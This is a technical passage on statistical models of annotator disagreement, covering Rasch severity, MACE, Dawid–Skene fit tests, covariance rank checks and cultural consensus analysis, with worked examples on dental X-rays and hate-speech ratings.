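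Many labels come from judgements of degree. Suppose two annotators both perceive a comment's offensiveness as 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. One flags comments from 3 upwards and the other from 4 upwards, so only the first flags this one. They will disagree again if they see it next month. They will also disagree about every other comment from 3 up to, but not including, 4, and agree about all the rest.

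This disagreement can be read as a difference in calibration around a single truth. The comment has an offensiveness of 3.4, and both annotators perceived it correctly. They differ only in the threshold at which they answer yes, as two people who read 24 degrees on a thermometer might disagree about whether the day is hot. Someone who knows both thresholds can correct for them and recover the single underlying quantity.

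The ratings of 3 and 4 could equally reflect two standards. The question may be about where offensiveness becomes unacceptable, in which case 3 and 4 are two answers to it.

Both readings lead to the same equation. If $\theta_j$ is the comment's offensiveness and $t_i$ is the annotator's threshold, the probability of a flag is

$$\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(s(\theta_j-t_i)\right)$$

With a steepness $s$ of 5, the first annotator flags the comment 88% of the time and the second 5%. For a given steepness, the flag rate depends only on the difference between offensiveness and threshold. The second annotator would flag at the same rate if they perceived everything as one point less offensive and had the first annotator's threshold of 3, so one can't tell from the flags whether the two people perceive the comment alike.

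Which reading is right depends on what researchers want the label to measure, so fitting the model more carefully won't settle it. If they want to know how offensive readers find the comment, the answer is 3.4 and the two annotators don't disagree. If they want to know whether it breaks a platform's rule, and the rule covers everything from 3 upwards, the second annotator applied the rule wrongly. If they want to know whether each person would like the comment removed, both answers are correct and no official threshold applies.

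### Severity in the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model extends the threshold idea to rating scales with several steps and to surveys with several questions. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used it to place 50,070 social media comments on one scale, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They recruited 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment they saw, on matters such as respect, insult and violence. If $p_k$ is the probability that annotator $i$ gives comment $j$ the rating $k$ on question $q$, the model is

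$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta_j-\delta_q-\gamma_i-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the comment's hatefulness and $\delta_q$ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for genocide than for disrespect because fewer comments qualify. $\tau_k$ sets how hard it is to move up from rating $k-1$ to rating $k$. The annotator's severity, $\gamma_i$, works like a personal threshold, so a "severe" annotator in this model is less likely to call a comment hateful. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings by about 2.7. If an annotator with severity 0 would choose the higher rating 73% of the time, an annotator with severity 2 would choose it 27% of the time.

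Differences in severity explain why some people rate almost everything higher than others do but rank the comments in much the same order. Kennedy and colleagues expect annotators with very different severities to give the same comment different ratings, so they look for consistency within each annotator rather than agreement between annotators.

To estimate severity, annotators must rate some of the same comments or be linked by a chain of other annotators who do. Otherwise a severe annotator looks the same as one who happened to receive milder comments. Each annotator in this study rated 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set, and the researchers planned for four annotators to rate each new comment.

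An annotator's severity can be treated as error or as perspective. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, interpret it as a direct measure of the annotator's perspective. But their model adjusts for that perspective to give each comment one score, and they removed annotators with extreme severity. They also removed people who answered too quickly, failed other checks or gave ratings that were much more erratic or more uniform than the model predicted, which left 8,472 of the 11,143 annotators. Someone with a coherent standard that ranks comments in an unusual order would also be flagged as erratic, so the check could exclude careful dissenters along with careless annotators.

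This filtering follows from the Rasch tradition. As Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters*, researchers in this tradition require the data to fit the model instead of adjusting the model to fit the data, and they treat poor fit as information about the annotators, the questions or the concept itself.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies the Rasch model without assuming a ground truth for hate labels. The standard model treats each response as correct or incorrect and gives each person an ability score. The researchers instead interpreted this score as a person's tendency to apply the label. They estimated eight scores per person, one for each social group mentioned in the comments, so someone could be strict about one group and lenient about another.

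Sachdeva and Boudol found that kind of variation in nine language models, which they placed on the scale calibrated by human annotators. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning they more readily rated comments as hateful. When the researchers let severity vary with the group a comment targeted, 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant, so one severity per model wasn't enough. All nine models had a lower threshold than expected for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. One response is to add dimensions. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026) does this with a model that infers the number of dimensions from the data.

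Stable groups of annotators can also appear when each item has only one true score. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024) model a rating as the sum of the item's true score, the annotator's systematic bias and random error. They allow the biases to form clusters and infer the number of clusters from the data. The model could find a strict group and a lenient group while still giving every item one true score.

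### Guessing in MACE

MACE, from Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, targets annotators who click through a task for the money. On each item, annotator $i$ copies the true label with probability $c_i$. Otherwise the annotator ignores the item and draws a label from a personal guessing pattern, in which label $l$ has probability $\xi_{il}$. If the true label is $k$, the probability of label $l$ is

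$$c_i\,[l=k]+(1-c_i)\,\xi_{il}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $l$ is the true label and 0 if it isn't. The forty people who press "no" on every comment have a $c_i$ of 0 and a guessing pattern that is 100% "no". Someone who clicks at random has the same $c_i$ but an even pattern. MACE has no item difficulty, and it assumes that annotators who try are always right. Hovy and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but it keeps the number of parameters small. With four labels, each annotator has 4 free numbers instead of the 12 in a full confusion matrix.

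There is some evidence that the guessing part detects real carelessness. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) fitted MACE to labels from an online game in which players classified phrases in a text. Some players had confessed to spamming, and the researchers examined one of them closely. MACE gave this player a $c_i$ of 0 and a guessing pattern with 99% on one label. An established player chosen for comparison had a $c_i$ of 0.92.

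A careful annotator can also get a low $c_i$. MACE reproduces the stricter minority's confusion matrix exactly with a $c_i$ of 0.6 and a guessing pattern that is 100% "insulting". It models people who read every comment and applied their standard without error as choosing "insulting" blindly 40% of the time. With two labels, $c_i$ is just the annotator's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it adds no information about attention beyond the confusion matrix. NUTMEG, a later extension of MACE, gives groups of annotators separate truths, but careless annotators with the same habit can also form a stable cluster.

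Li and colleagues keep MACE's switch between serious and careless answers but replace the item's true label with a probability for each label. Under their model, a hundred serious annotators can split 60/40 without anyone making an error, because each draws an answer from the item's 60/40 distribution. But that distribution is the same for everyone, so the model has no term for a person who would take the same side every time.

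### When the parameters trade off

With few labels per item, difficulty, low ability and guessing are hard to tell apart. Suppose five annotators label one comment and three of them are right. Here are three explanations in terms of the item-response formula, with discrimination fixed at 1:

| Explanation | Ability | Difficulty | Guessing floor | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able annotators, hard comment | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 60% |
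| Less able annotators, ordinary comment | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Hard comment, mostly guesses | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 60% |

All three give the observed vote the same probability. The annotators' work on other comments helps tell them apart, since able annotators should do well on those too, but it doesn't determine the scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every ability and halving every easiness in GLAD. Priors are needed to fix the values.

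Collecting more comments does little to improve the difficulty estimate for any one comment, because that estimate depends mainly on the comment's own labels. Suppose the true label and the annotators' abilities were known, and annotators were right 80% of the time on one comment. A rough 95% interval for that accuracy would run from 39% to 96% with seven labels, and from 74% to 85% with 200. In the data from the online game, the median item had seven labels, and Paun and colleagues judged the labels too sparse to fit the models with item difficulty.

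Even where all the models can be fitted, they may recover the true labels about equally well. Paun and colleagues compared them on 800 sentence pairs, each with ten labels and a reference answer. Dawid–Skene was right on 92% of the pairs. Two other models were right on 93%: MACE, which includes guessing but not difficulty, and a model with ability and difficulty but no guessing. Each model can therefore be useful for inferring labels, but these scores are little reason to prefer one explanation of the annotators' disagreement over another. On dental X-rays and language data, however, models with item difficulty reproduce the annotators' own labels more closely than Dawid–Skene does.

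## Testing whether a single-truth model fits

To judge a fitted model, statisticians compare the labels they collected with the labels the model would generate. They can compare how often pairs of annotators agree, how often each full pattern of votes occurs, or how many "yes" votes each item receives. They can also test how well the model predicts labels left out of the fitting. A model that passes one of these checks can fail another.

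### Covariances between pairs of annotators

The covariance test needs only the labels and at least four annotators. Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, for both the annotators' labels and the true label $Y$. Let $\psi_i$ be annotator $i$'s sensitivity and $\eta_i$ the specificity. The annotator's average label is $2\psi_i-1$ on items whose true label is "yes" and $1-2\eta_i$ on the others. One formula covers both cases:

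$$E[f_i\mid Y]=(\psi_i-\eta_i)+s_iY,\qquad s_i=\psi_i+\eta_i-1$$

The number $s_i$ measures skill. It is 1 for someone who never errs and 0 for someone who presses "no" every time. If errors are conditionally independent, the labels of two annotators vary together only because both depend on $Y$. Their covariance is therefore the product of their skills and the variance of $Y$:

$$c_{ij}=(1-b^2)\,s_i s_j$$

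Here $b$ is the share of items whose true label is "yes" minus the share whose true label is "no". Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) prove this result in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* and use it to rank annotators without an answer key. The covariances between different annotators form a matrix of rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same list of skills. The diagonal doesn't follow this pattern because it holds each annotator's own variance.

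For four annotators, the formula implies that

$$c_{12}\,c_{34}=c_{13}\,c_{24}=(1-b^2)^2\,s_1s_2s_3s_4$$

We can check the first equality without knowing any annotator's skill or any true label. Three annotators are too few for this check, because their three covariances are only enough to calculate their skills.

The test can distinguish two cases that looked alike in the confusion matrix. Of the 100 comments, the majority finds 50 insulting and a stricter minority finds 70. Annotators 1 and 2 belong to the majority. Annotators 3 and 4 either hold the stricter standard or are unskilled and mistake 40% of the harmless comments for insults.

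| Annotators 3 and 4 | $c_{12}$ | $c_{34}$ | $c_{13}$ and $c_{24}$ | $c_{12}c_{34}$ | $c_{13}c_{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, with independent errors | 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Stricter standard | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Unskilled, misled by the same 20 comments | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The data with independent errors pass the test, and the data with the stricter standard fail. The data in the last row fail by exactly the same amount, because annotators who misjudge the same 20 comments give the same labels as annotators who hold the stricter standard. The test therefore detects shared errors, regardless of their cause.

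Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, turn the equality into a way of finding out who depends on whom. For each pair of annotators $i$ and $j$, they add up the violations over all other pairs $k$ and $l$:

$$\sum_{k,l}\left|c_{ij}c_{kl}-c_{il}c_{kj}\right|$$

A high score suggests that $i$ and $j$ make the same mistakes. The researchers tested the score on an open competition to find mutations in DNA, where the annotators were more than 100 computer programs from laboratories around the world. In one dataset whose true answers the organisers had released, groups of programs made strongly correlated errors, and the researchers could identify the groups from the score without using those answers. A mutation is either present or absent, so the rank-one pattern clearly failed in a task with a single truth.

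Parisi and colleagues prove that the rank of the matrix rises from one to two when one group aims at a different set of answers. They call such a group a cartel because they imagine people trying to corrupt the result, but the algebra has no term for motive and would be the same for honest annotators with their own answer key. Anthropologists use a related rule, based on the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues, to decide whether a group shares one key.

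In real data, sampling error in the covariances keeps the two products from being exactly equal. *randomLCA* (Beath, 2017) includes the full results for five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays, so we can compute their covariances. For the first four dentists, $c_{12}c_{34}$ is 0.0256 and $c_{13}c_{24}$ is 0.0328. The gap is about 3.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the covariances themselves look unremarkable.

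The test can also miss a serious fault. Suppose ten annotators label a set of items, half of them obvious and half so hard that everybody guesses. Every pair of annotators has a covariance of 0.5, so the matrix has rank one. A Dawid–Skene model in which everyone has an accuracy of 85% on every item produces the same covariances. But the annotators are unanimous on 50% of the items, while the model predicts only 21%. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show that the three-way covariances also have a rank-one structure, which gives more equations to check. These wouldn't help here if "yes" and "no" were equally common, because all the three-way covariances would then be zero under both descriptions.

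### Counting whole patterns of votes

Chi-square tests use everything the annotators did, and not only their pairwise agreement. Five dentists answering yes or no can produce 32 patterns of votes, from five "no" answers to five "yes" answers. For each pattern $r$, let $n_r$ be the number of X-rays that received it and $e_r$ the number the fitted model predicts. Pearson's statistic and the likelihood-ratio statistic are

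$$X^2=\sum_r\frac{(n_r-e_r)^2}{e_r},\qquad G^2=2\sum_r n_r\ln\frac{n_r}{e_r}$$

Both statistics are zero when every prediction is exact. If the model is right and the table is well filled, both should be close to the degrees of freedom. To get the degrees of freedom, subtract one and the number of parameters from the number of patterns. The Dawid–Skene model for five dentists has 11 parameters (two error rates for each dentist and one prevalence), which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. If the model is correct, a value above 31 would occur only 5% of the time.

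For the 3,869 X-rays in Beath's table, $X^2$ is 132 and $G^2$ is 130, so the Dawid–Skene model clearly does not fit. The pattern in which all five dentists saw decay contributes most to the misfit. It occurred 100 times, and the model predicts 58.

With three annotators and two labels, the single-truth model has zero degrees of freedom. It will therefore usually fit perfectly whether or not its assumptions are true, and no chi-square test could reveal that they are false. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the error rates in this case and points out that the formulas have no basis if conditional independence fails.

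### Sparse tables and the bootstrap

Adding annotators soon leaves most of the table empty. Twenty annotators can produce more than a million patterns of yes and no votes, so in a dataset of a few thousand items nearly every pattern occurs once or never. The theory that gives the cut-off of 31 assumes reasonably large expected counts and doesn't hold when they are close to zero.

One symptom is that $X^2$ and $G^2$ diverge. For the dentists they were close, at 132 and 130. *Latent class modeling to compare testing platforms for detection of antibodies* reports a model with 48 degrees of freedom that had a $G^2$ of 68 and an $X^2$ of 145. The $G^2$ gives a p-value of 0.03, which is borderline evidence of misfit, while the $X^2$ gives one far below 0.001.

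*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* measured how sparse data affect tests of model fit, using diagnostic test results for a gut infection. In that dataset, 90.4% of the observations were either positive on every diagnostic test or negative on every one, so very few showed any other pattern. When the researchers simulated data from a correct model, the standard fit tests rejected that model between 0.2% and 11.6% of the time, depending on the statistic and the model.

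The usual remedy is a parametric bootstrap, which replaces the theoretical cut-off with a simulated one:

1. Fit the model to the real labels and calculate the misfit statistic.
2. Generate an artificial dataset of the same size from the fitted model.
3. Fit the model again to the artificial data and calculate the same statistic.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several hundred times.

The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that the model fits at least as badly as it fits the real one. The artificial tables are as sparse as the real table, so sparseness affects the measured fit of both.

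The bootstrap can also help decide how many hidden classes the data require. The standard theory for the likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply here, because a one-class model is a two-class model in which one class has size zero, which puts a parameter at the edge of its range. Beath tested one class against two on records of four signs of a heart attack. Adding a second class improved the fit to the real data more than it did for any of 999 datasets simulated from the one-class model.

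van Kollenburg, Mulder and Vermunt (2018), in *The Lazy Bootstrap*, warn that even bootstrap p-values become unreliable for these overall statistics when the number of possible patterns is very large. They suggest testing a feature that can be calculated directly from the labels, such as the association between two annotators or the number of items on which everybody said yes. This also removes the third step, which takes most of the computing time. In their simulations, with six yes/no variables, the method hardly ever rejected a correct two-class model. When the data really came from three classes, the tests based on overall association usually noticed, except in samples of 100 with fairly noisy answers. Passing such a test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence for the model.

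### Posterior predictive checks

Posterior predictive checks apply the same idea to Bayesian models. A Bayesian fit gives many plausible sets of error rates instead of one best set. The researcher draws one of these sets, generates artificial labels from it, calculates a chosen statistic and repeats. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 or 1 indicates misfit, because the real statistic is then higher or lower than almost all the artificial ones.

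The choice of statistic matters a great deal. The first dentist reported decay on 339 X-rays, and the Dawid–Skene fit also predicts 339. It matches the totals of the other four dentists equally well, because each dentist has error rates that the fitting procedure can adjust. A check based on each annotator's total would therefore pass. No parameter belongs to an individual X-ray, so the votes per X-ray are a much harder test:

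| Dentists who saw decay | X-rays observed | Dawid–Skene | With an extra term for each X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,880 | 1,836 | 1,882 |
| 1 | 1,065 | 1,156 | 1,055 |
| 2 | 404 | 313 | 423 |
| 3 | 247 | 290 | 235 |
| 4 | 173 | 216 | 171 |
| 5 | 100 | 58 | 102 |

If we simulated datasets from the Dawid–Skene fit with its error rates held fixed, each would typically have between 43 and 74 X-rays with five votes, and almost none would reach 100. The model predicts too many X-rays with one, three or four votes and too few with two.

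The last column comes from another model in Beath's paper. It keeps the two true states, decayed and sound, but gives each X-ray a random effect, an unobserved quantity that makes all five dentists more likely, or all five less likely, to report decay on it. This effect can be thought of as how decayed the tooth looks, separate from whether it is decayed. The model adds only one parameter, for the strength of the effect, and lowers $X^2$ from 132 to 45. It still fails the test, because with 19 degrees of freedom a correct model would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand datasets. That probability is approximate because some cells have small expected counts.

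Han and colleagues ran similar checks on a larger scale, comparing 18 versions of their item-response model on two datasets. One has five dentists and about 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 crowd workers judged whether one sentence implied the other in about 3,000 sentence pairs. A table of vote patterns would be useless for the second dataset, since 200 annotators can produce about $10^{60}$ patterns. The researchers instead checked the number of positive votes each annotator gave and each item received.

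The Dawid–Skene model predicted too many items with middling vote counts. We would expect this if items differ in difficulty, because real mistakes then concentrate on the hard items and leave the easy ones unanimous. Adding item difficulty corrected much of the misfit while still giving each item one true label.

That result weakens any argument that infers several legitimate answers directly from the failure of a Dawid–Skene model. The simple model failed in a similar way when the question was whether a tooth is decayed and when it was whether one sentence implies another, although a single truth is much more plausible for the tooth. No model passed every check on the crowd data, so difficulty didn't explain all of the misfit. The rest could come from workers who shared a reading of "implies", from careless workers, or from a formula that describes difficulty badly.

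### Predicting a label left out

A model with more parameters can match the observed labels better simply because it has more freedom to follow chance variation. Leave-one-out prediction guards against this. It removes one label, uses all the others to predict it, records the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that the annotator actually chose, and repeats this for every label:

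$$\text{score}=\sum_n\log p(y_n\mid y_{-n})$$

Here $y_n$ is the label left out and $y_{-n}$ is all the others. A label predicted with probability 0.8 adds −0.22 to the score, and one predicted with probability 0.1 adds −2.30, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Fitting a model thousands of times would be slow, so Han and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one fit.

The score ranks models but sets no threshold for adequate fit, so the best of 18 models may still describe the labels poorly. The procedure also uses the annotator's other labels and the item's other labels to predict the left-out one. A model can therefore score well by learning regularities in the labels, and the score doesn't show why those regularities exist. In the earlier example where a single answer key reproduced two standards almost perfectly, the single-key model would predict left-out labels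 about as well as a model with two keys.

*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) combines tests to narrow down why a model doesn't fit. The researchers asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food. Standard models assume that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed, but a chi-square test and a posterior predictive check both rejected this assumption. A mixture of two populations can violate the assumption even if it holds within each population, so the researchers designed another predictive check to test whether their respondents formed a single population. This check did not reject a single population, which left interactions among the options as the likelier explanation. A rejection would have shown that the groups differed, but not why.

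### A rejection refutes a bundle of assumptions

The Dawid–Skene model combines at least four assumptions:

- Each item has one true label.
- Annotators err independently once that label is known.
- All items with the same true label are equally difficult.
- Each annotator's error rates stay the same throughout the task.

A failed test shows that at least one of these is false, and any of the last three can be false while the first is true. For this reason, Jaffe and colleagues list equal difficulty and independence as separate limitations of the model.

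Medical tests can show dependence even when there is a single truth, such as whether a person has a parasite. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, examine tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Some uninfected people have traces of blood in their urine for another reason, which may cause false positives on more than one test. Light infections create a different kind of dependence, because several tests may miss them at once.

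Changes in skill can produce the same misfit as differences in difficulty. If everyone labels the items in the same order and grows tired, they make more errors on the later items, which then look harder. Fatigue is one possible reason agreement on the Setswana tweets fell in the later batches. Giving each annotator the items in a different random order would prevent fatigue from consistently affecting the same items.

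Each test is more sensitive to some of these failures than to others. Unequal covariance products suggest that particular annotators share errors. Too many unanimous items suggest varying difficulty, and a decline between batches suggests fatigue. None of the tests responds only to a second legitimate answer. Experts and novices, for example, can form separate groups even when only one answer is correct.

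### A good fit leaves other explanations open

If we put no limits on the hidden variable, a model that passes every test would establish little about whether one truth per item is enough. Suppes and Zanotti (1981) prove in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* that some hidden variable makes a set of two-valued responses conditionally independent exactly when the responses have a joint probability distribution. A table that records all the annotators' labels for each item always supplies such a distribution, so for two-valued labels such a hidden variable always exists.

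We can prove the less obvious direction for the dentists by giving the hidden variable 32 values, one for each pattern of votes, and making each value as common as its pattern. If an X-ray has the value "yes, no, no, no, yes", the first and fifth dentists are certain to report decay and the others are certain not to. The hidden value fixes every response, so once we know it, one dentist's response adds no information about another's. The responses are therefore conditionally independent, and the model fits perfectly.

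Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, extend the result to responses with any finite number of values and to continuous responses. The construction would therefore work for five-point ratings as well as yes/no labels. It would work whether annotators shared one standard, used several or answered at random.

Suppes and Zanotti emphasise that the artificial character of this variable "severely limits its scientific interest". Sorting X-rays into 32 kinds by the votes they received isn't a discovery about teeth. A Dawid–Skene model with two true labels is far more restricted, which is why it could fail on the dentists' data. According to a theorem in the 1996 collection, if two responses must depend on the hidden variable in the same way, the variable exists only when their correlation isn't negative. Two annotators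 who contradict each other more often than chance would therefore refute a model with that restriction. A good fit is informative only to the extent that the model could have failed, and each term researchers add for difficulty, guessing or dependence makes failure less likely.

Even fairly simple models can fit about equally well but have different implications. Beath compared several on the X-rays using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

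| Model | What it assumes about the X-rays | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Two states | 15,021.6 |
| Three classes | Three states | 14,962.9 |
| Two classes with a random effect | Two states, with variation within each | 14,944.7 |
| One continuous scale | No separate states, only degrees of decay | 14,938.3 |

The last model has the lowest value. Beath notes that, without a prior reason to prefer two states, we could conclude that decay is a matter of degree and that each dentist has a personal threshold for reporting it. The third-to-last model would support saying that some dentists miss decay, while the last supports saying that they apply a higher threshold, yet the two values differ by only 24.6 points and both are near 15,000. The last two models differ by only 6.4 points.

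Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that a model that describes the dependence between annotators wrongly can give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few annotators, comparing likelihoods or running other checks may not reveal which form of dependence is right. As Koukounari and colleagues explain, one such model gives each item a random effect, like the one for the X-rays. Another assumes that annotators always classify some items correctly and can err only on the rest. The two are typically hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, and most diagnostic studies have fewer than ten.

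With three annotators, two different accounts of their accuracy can predict the same pattern of votes. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common. In the first account, each annotator is right 80% of the time on every item. In the second, everyone is right on 36% of the items, which are clear, and guesses on the other 64%. Under both accounts, the annotators should be unanimous on 52% of the items, with the remaining 48% spread equally across the six possible split votes, so no number of items could distinguish the two. Yet average accuracy is 80% in the first account and only 68% in the second. A fourth annotator would help a little, since the predicted rates of unanimity would then be 41% and 44%.

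If the guessed items in the second account are ambiguous rather than difficult, even the 68% figure is misleading, because it counts half the labels on those items as mistakes when no mistake was possible.

Outside information can resolve much of the uncertainty about error rates. In a follow-up study by Albert and Dodd, summarised by the National Institutes of Health, a reliable reference test supplied the true label for some cases. Knowing even a small percentage of the labels made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Koukounari and colleagues also recommend collecting such information, especially where an infection is rare. For schistosomiasis, they suggest testing urine for the parasite's DNA.

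This remedy requires a reference that is better than the annotators' judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a well-defined objective truth may not exist in tasks such as sentiment analysis. A panel of experts could still supply reference labels for a set of insulting comments, which would make the error rates stable. But those rates would measure departures from the panel's standard, so an annotator could score badly even if careful readers might agree with them.

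## Cultural consensus analysis: does a group share one answer key?

Anthropologists often have no expert panel to consult, because the people they interview are themselves the authority on the answers. If people in a town disagree about whether a disease needs a hot or a cold remedy, a researcher can't look up who is right. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed estimating both the answers and each person's knowledge of them from how often people agree with each other. This method, cultural consensus analysis, assumes that the group shares a single answer key, but the data can contradict that assumption.

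### Knowing and guessing

In this model, an annotator either knows the answer to a question or guesses. The probability of knowing it, $D_i$, is the annotator's cultural competence. A guess is equally likely to land on any of the $L$ options, so the annotator answers correctly with probability

$$D_i+\frac{1-D_i}{L}$$

With five options, someone with a competence of 0.7 is right 76% of the time, because they know 70% of the answers and guess a fifth of the rest correctly. MACE similarly separates known answers from guesses, but gives each annotator a personal guessing pattern. With two options, the consensus model is the one-coin version of Dawid–Skene, and competence is twice the accuracy minus one, so Ana, who was right 90% of the time, has a competence of 0.8.

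The model assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that annotators answer independently given that key, and that each annotator's competence is the same on every question.

Two annotators can match in three ways. Both may know the answer, one may know it while the other guesses it, or both may guess and happen to choose the same option. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected share of matching answers, $m_{ij}$:

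$$m_{ij}=D_iD_j+\frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_iD_j=\frac{L\,m_{ij}-1}{L-1}$$

The expression on the far right is the pair's agreement corrected for guessing. Ana, Ben and Cleo form three pairs, which is enough to solve for their three competences, but 41 annotators give 820 equations for 41 unknowns. Because of chance matches, no set of competences will satisfy all the equations, so Romney and colleagues use a form of factor analysis to find the set that minimizes the squared errors.

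A small example from the paper shows why more annotators help. Four students answered the same 40 true/false questions. Two of them gave the same answer to 34 questions, or 85%, which is 0.70 after the correction. We can calculate the best student's competence, as we did for Ana, from any trio that includes that student. The three such trios give 0.99, 0.48 and 0.42. Both low values come from trios with a student who was mostly guessing, so that student's agreement figures are small and noisy. Fitting all six pairs at once gives 0.90, while the best student's actual score implies 0.80. Even so, the four students' answers recovered 37 of the 40 correct answers. The students had split two against two on the other three questions.

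These four came from a group of 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who took the general knowledge test so that the researchers could compare the results with known answers. For the full group, the competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' scores. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 answers, missing only a false statement that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus, which most students thought was true. "True" is an error in the key to a general knowledge test, but it would be the right entry in a record of what these students believe about the film. The method estimates the answers a group shares, and checking whether they are correct requires outside knowledge.

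Romney and colleagues then applied the method to interviews from a Guatemalan town, where women had sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed a hot or a cold remedy. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variance in the contagion answers and the second for 8%. The average competence of the 24 women was 0.82, so the researchers accepted a single key. The first two factors accounted for 23% and 20% of the variance in the remedy answers, and 11 of the 23 women who did this task had negative values on the first. The researchers reanalyzed the answers of the 12 women with positive values and still found no dominant factor. They concluded that the women did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

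### The three-to-one rule

The usual check for a single key uses the eigenvalues of the agreement matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement a single pattern accounts for. If the model is right, each off-diagonal entry is the product of two respondents' competences, apart from chance, as in the rank-one covariance test. The first eigenvalue should therefore be much larger than the second.

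Romney and colleagues say the first eigenvalue should be "several times" the second but don't give a number. For the 41 students, the eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of just over five. Later researchers settled on a ratio of at least three. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, lists this among the usual criteria, along with a reasonably high average competence and no negative competences. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, call such criteria rules of thumb.

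A significance test would adjust its cut-off to the size of the dataset so that a true single-key model failed at a known rate. The three-to-one rule uses the same cut-off for every dataset. Suppose everyone shares one key and has a competence of 0.5, and they answer so many questions that chance plays no part. If we put ones on the diagonal of the matrix, for each person's agreement with themselves, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues for $N$ annotators is

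$$\frac{1+(N-1)\times 0.25}{1-0.25}$$

The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is 2.3 for four annotators, 4.3 for ten and 14.3 for forty. The group of four fails the rule even though its members share an answer key, as in the larger groups. If we put squared competences on the diagonal instead, the second eigenvalue is zero and every group passes.

The rule can also pass a group that has two keys. Suppose the majority and the stricter minority, who agree on 80 of 100 comments, each have 20 annotators who apply their standard without error. Corrected for guessing, agreement is 1 within each side and 0.6 between them. The first eigenvalue is 32 and the second is 8, a ratio of four. Everyone has a positive competence of about 0.89, so the group meets all three of Aunger's criteria. Two equal groups of perfectly consistent annotators will exceed the ratio of three whenever their keys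 agree on more than three quarters of the questions.

Researchers don't always apply the rule strictly. Aunger cites a study that claimed a consensus with ratios of around 2.5.

### Is agreement the same as culture?

Aunger mainly objects to defining culture as what a group's members agree on. For Aunger, a belief is cultural if people learned it from others, however many hold it. Beliefs about hot and cold foods and remedies descend from ancient Greek medicine, so people must have passed them on, yet studies repeatedly find too little agreement to meet the consensus criteria. People can also agree on something they didn't learn from others. In a study by Boster and Weller, Americans sorted foods into "hot" and "cold" about as consistently as people whose culture has an explicit system for doing so. The Americans had no such system and seem to have relied on the food's spiciness and serving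 temperature.

The American example also shows that people can agree on an unfamiliar question by improvising in the same way. High agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that they had a settled standard before anyone asked. If the aim is only to predict the group's answers, a shared key is useful wherever it came from, and whether it counts as "culture" is arguably a question of wording.

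Aunger also tested the method on interviews with 450 people in the Ituri Forest of central Africa about which foods they avoid. Aunger reran the analysis repeatedly, changing which people or questions to include or how to code the answers, and the resulting keys differed significantly. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group gave keys that varied almost as much as those from different ethnic groups. A person's competence also depended on whom Aunger grouped them with.

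Aunger concedes that some of these manipulations, such as recoding answers as missing, are not normal practice. Any estimate will also vary somewhat from sample to sample. The result for random samples is harder to dismiss, because Romney and colleagues present small samples as a strength of the method. They calculate that nine annotators with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle a true/false question correctly, with at least 99% confidence, at least 95% of the time. If samples from one ethnic group give clearly different keys, the group's average competence may be below 0.7, or its members may not share a key. Either way, a difference between two groups' keys means little until researchers compare it with the difference between random samples from the same group.

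### Competence and luck

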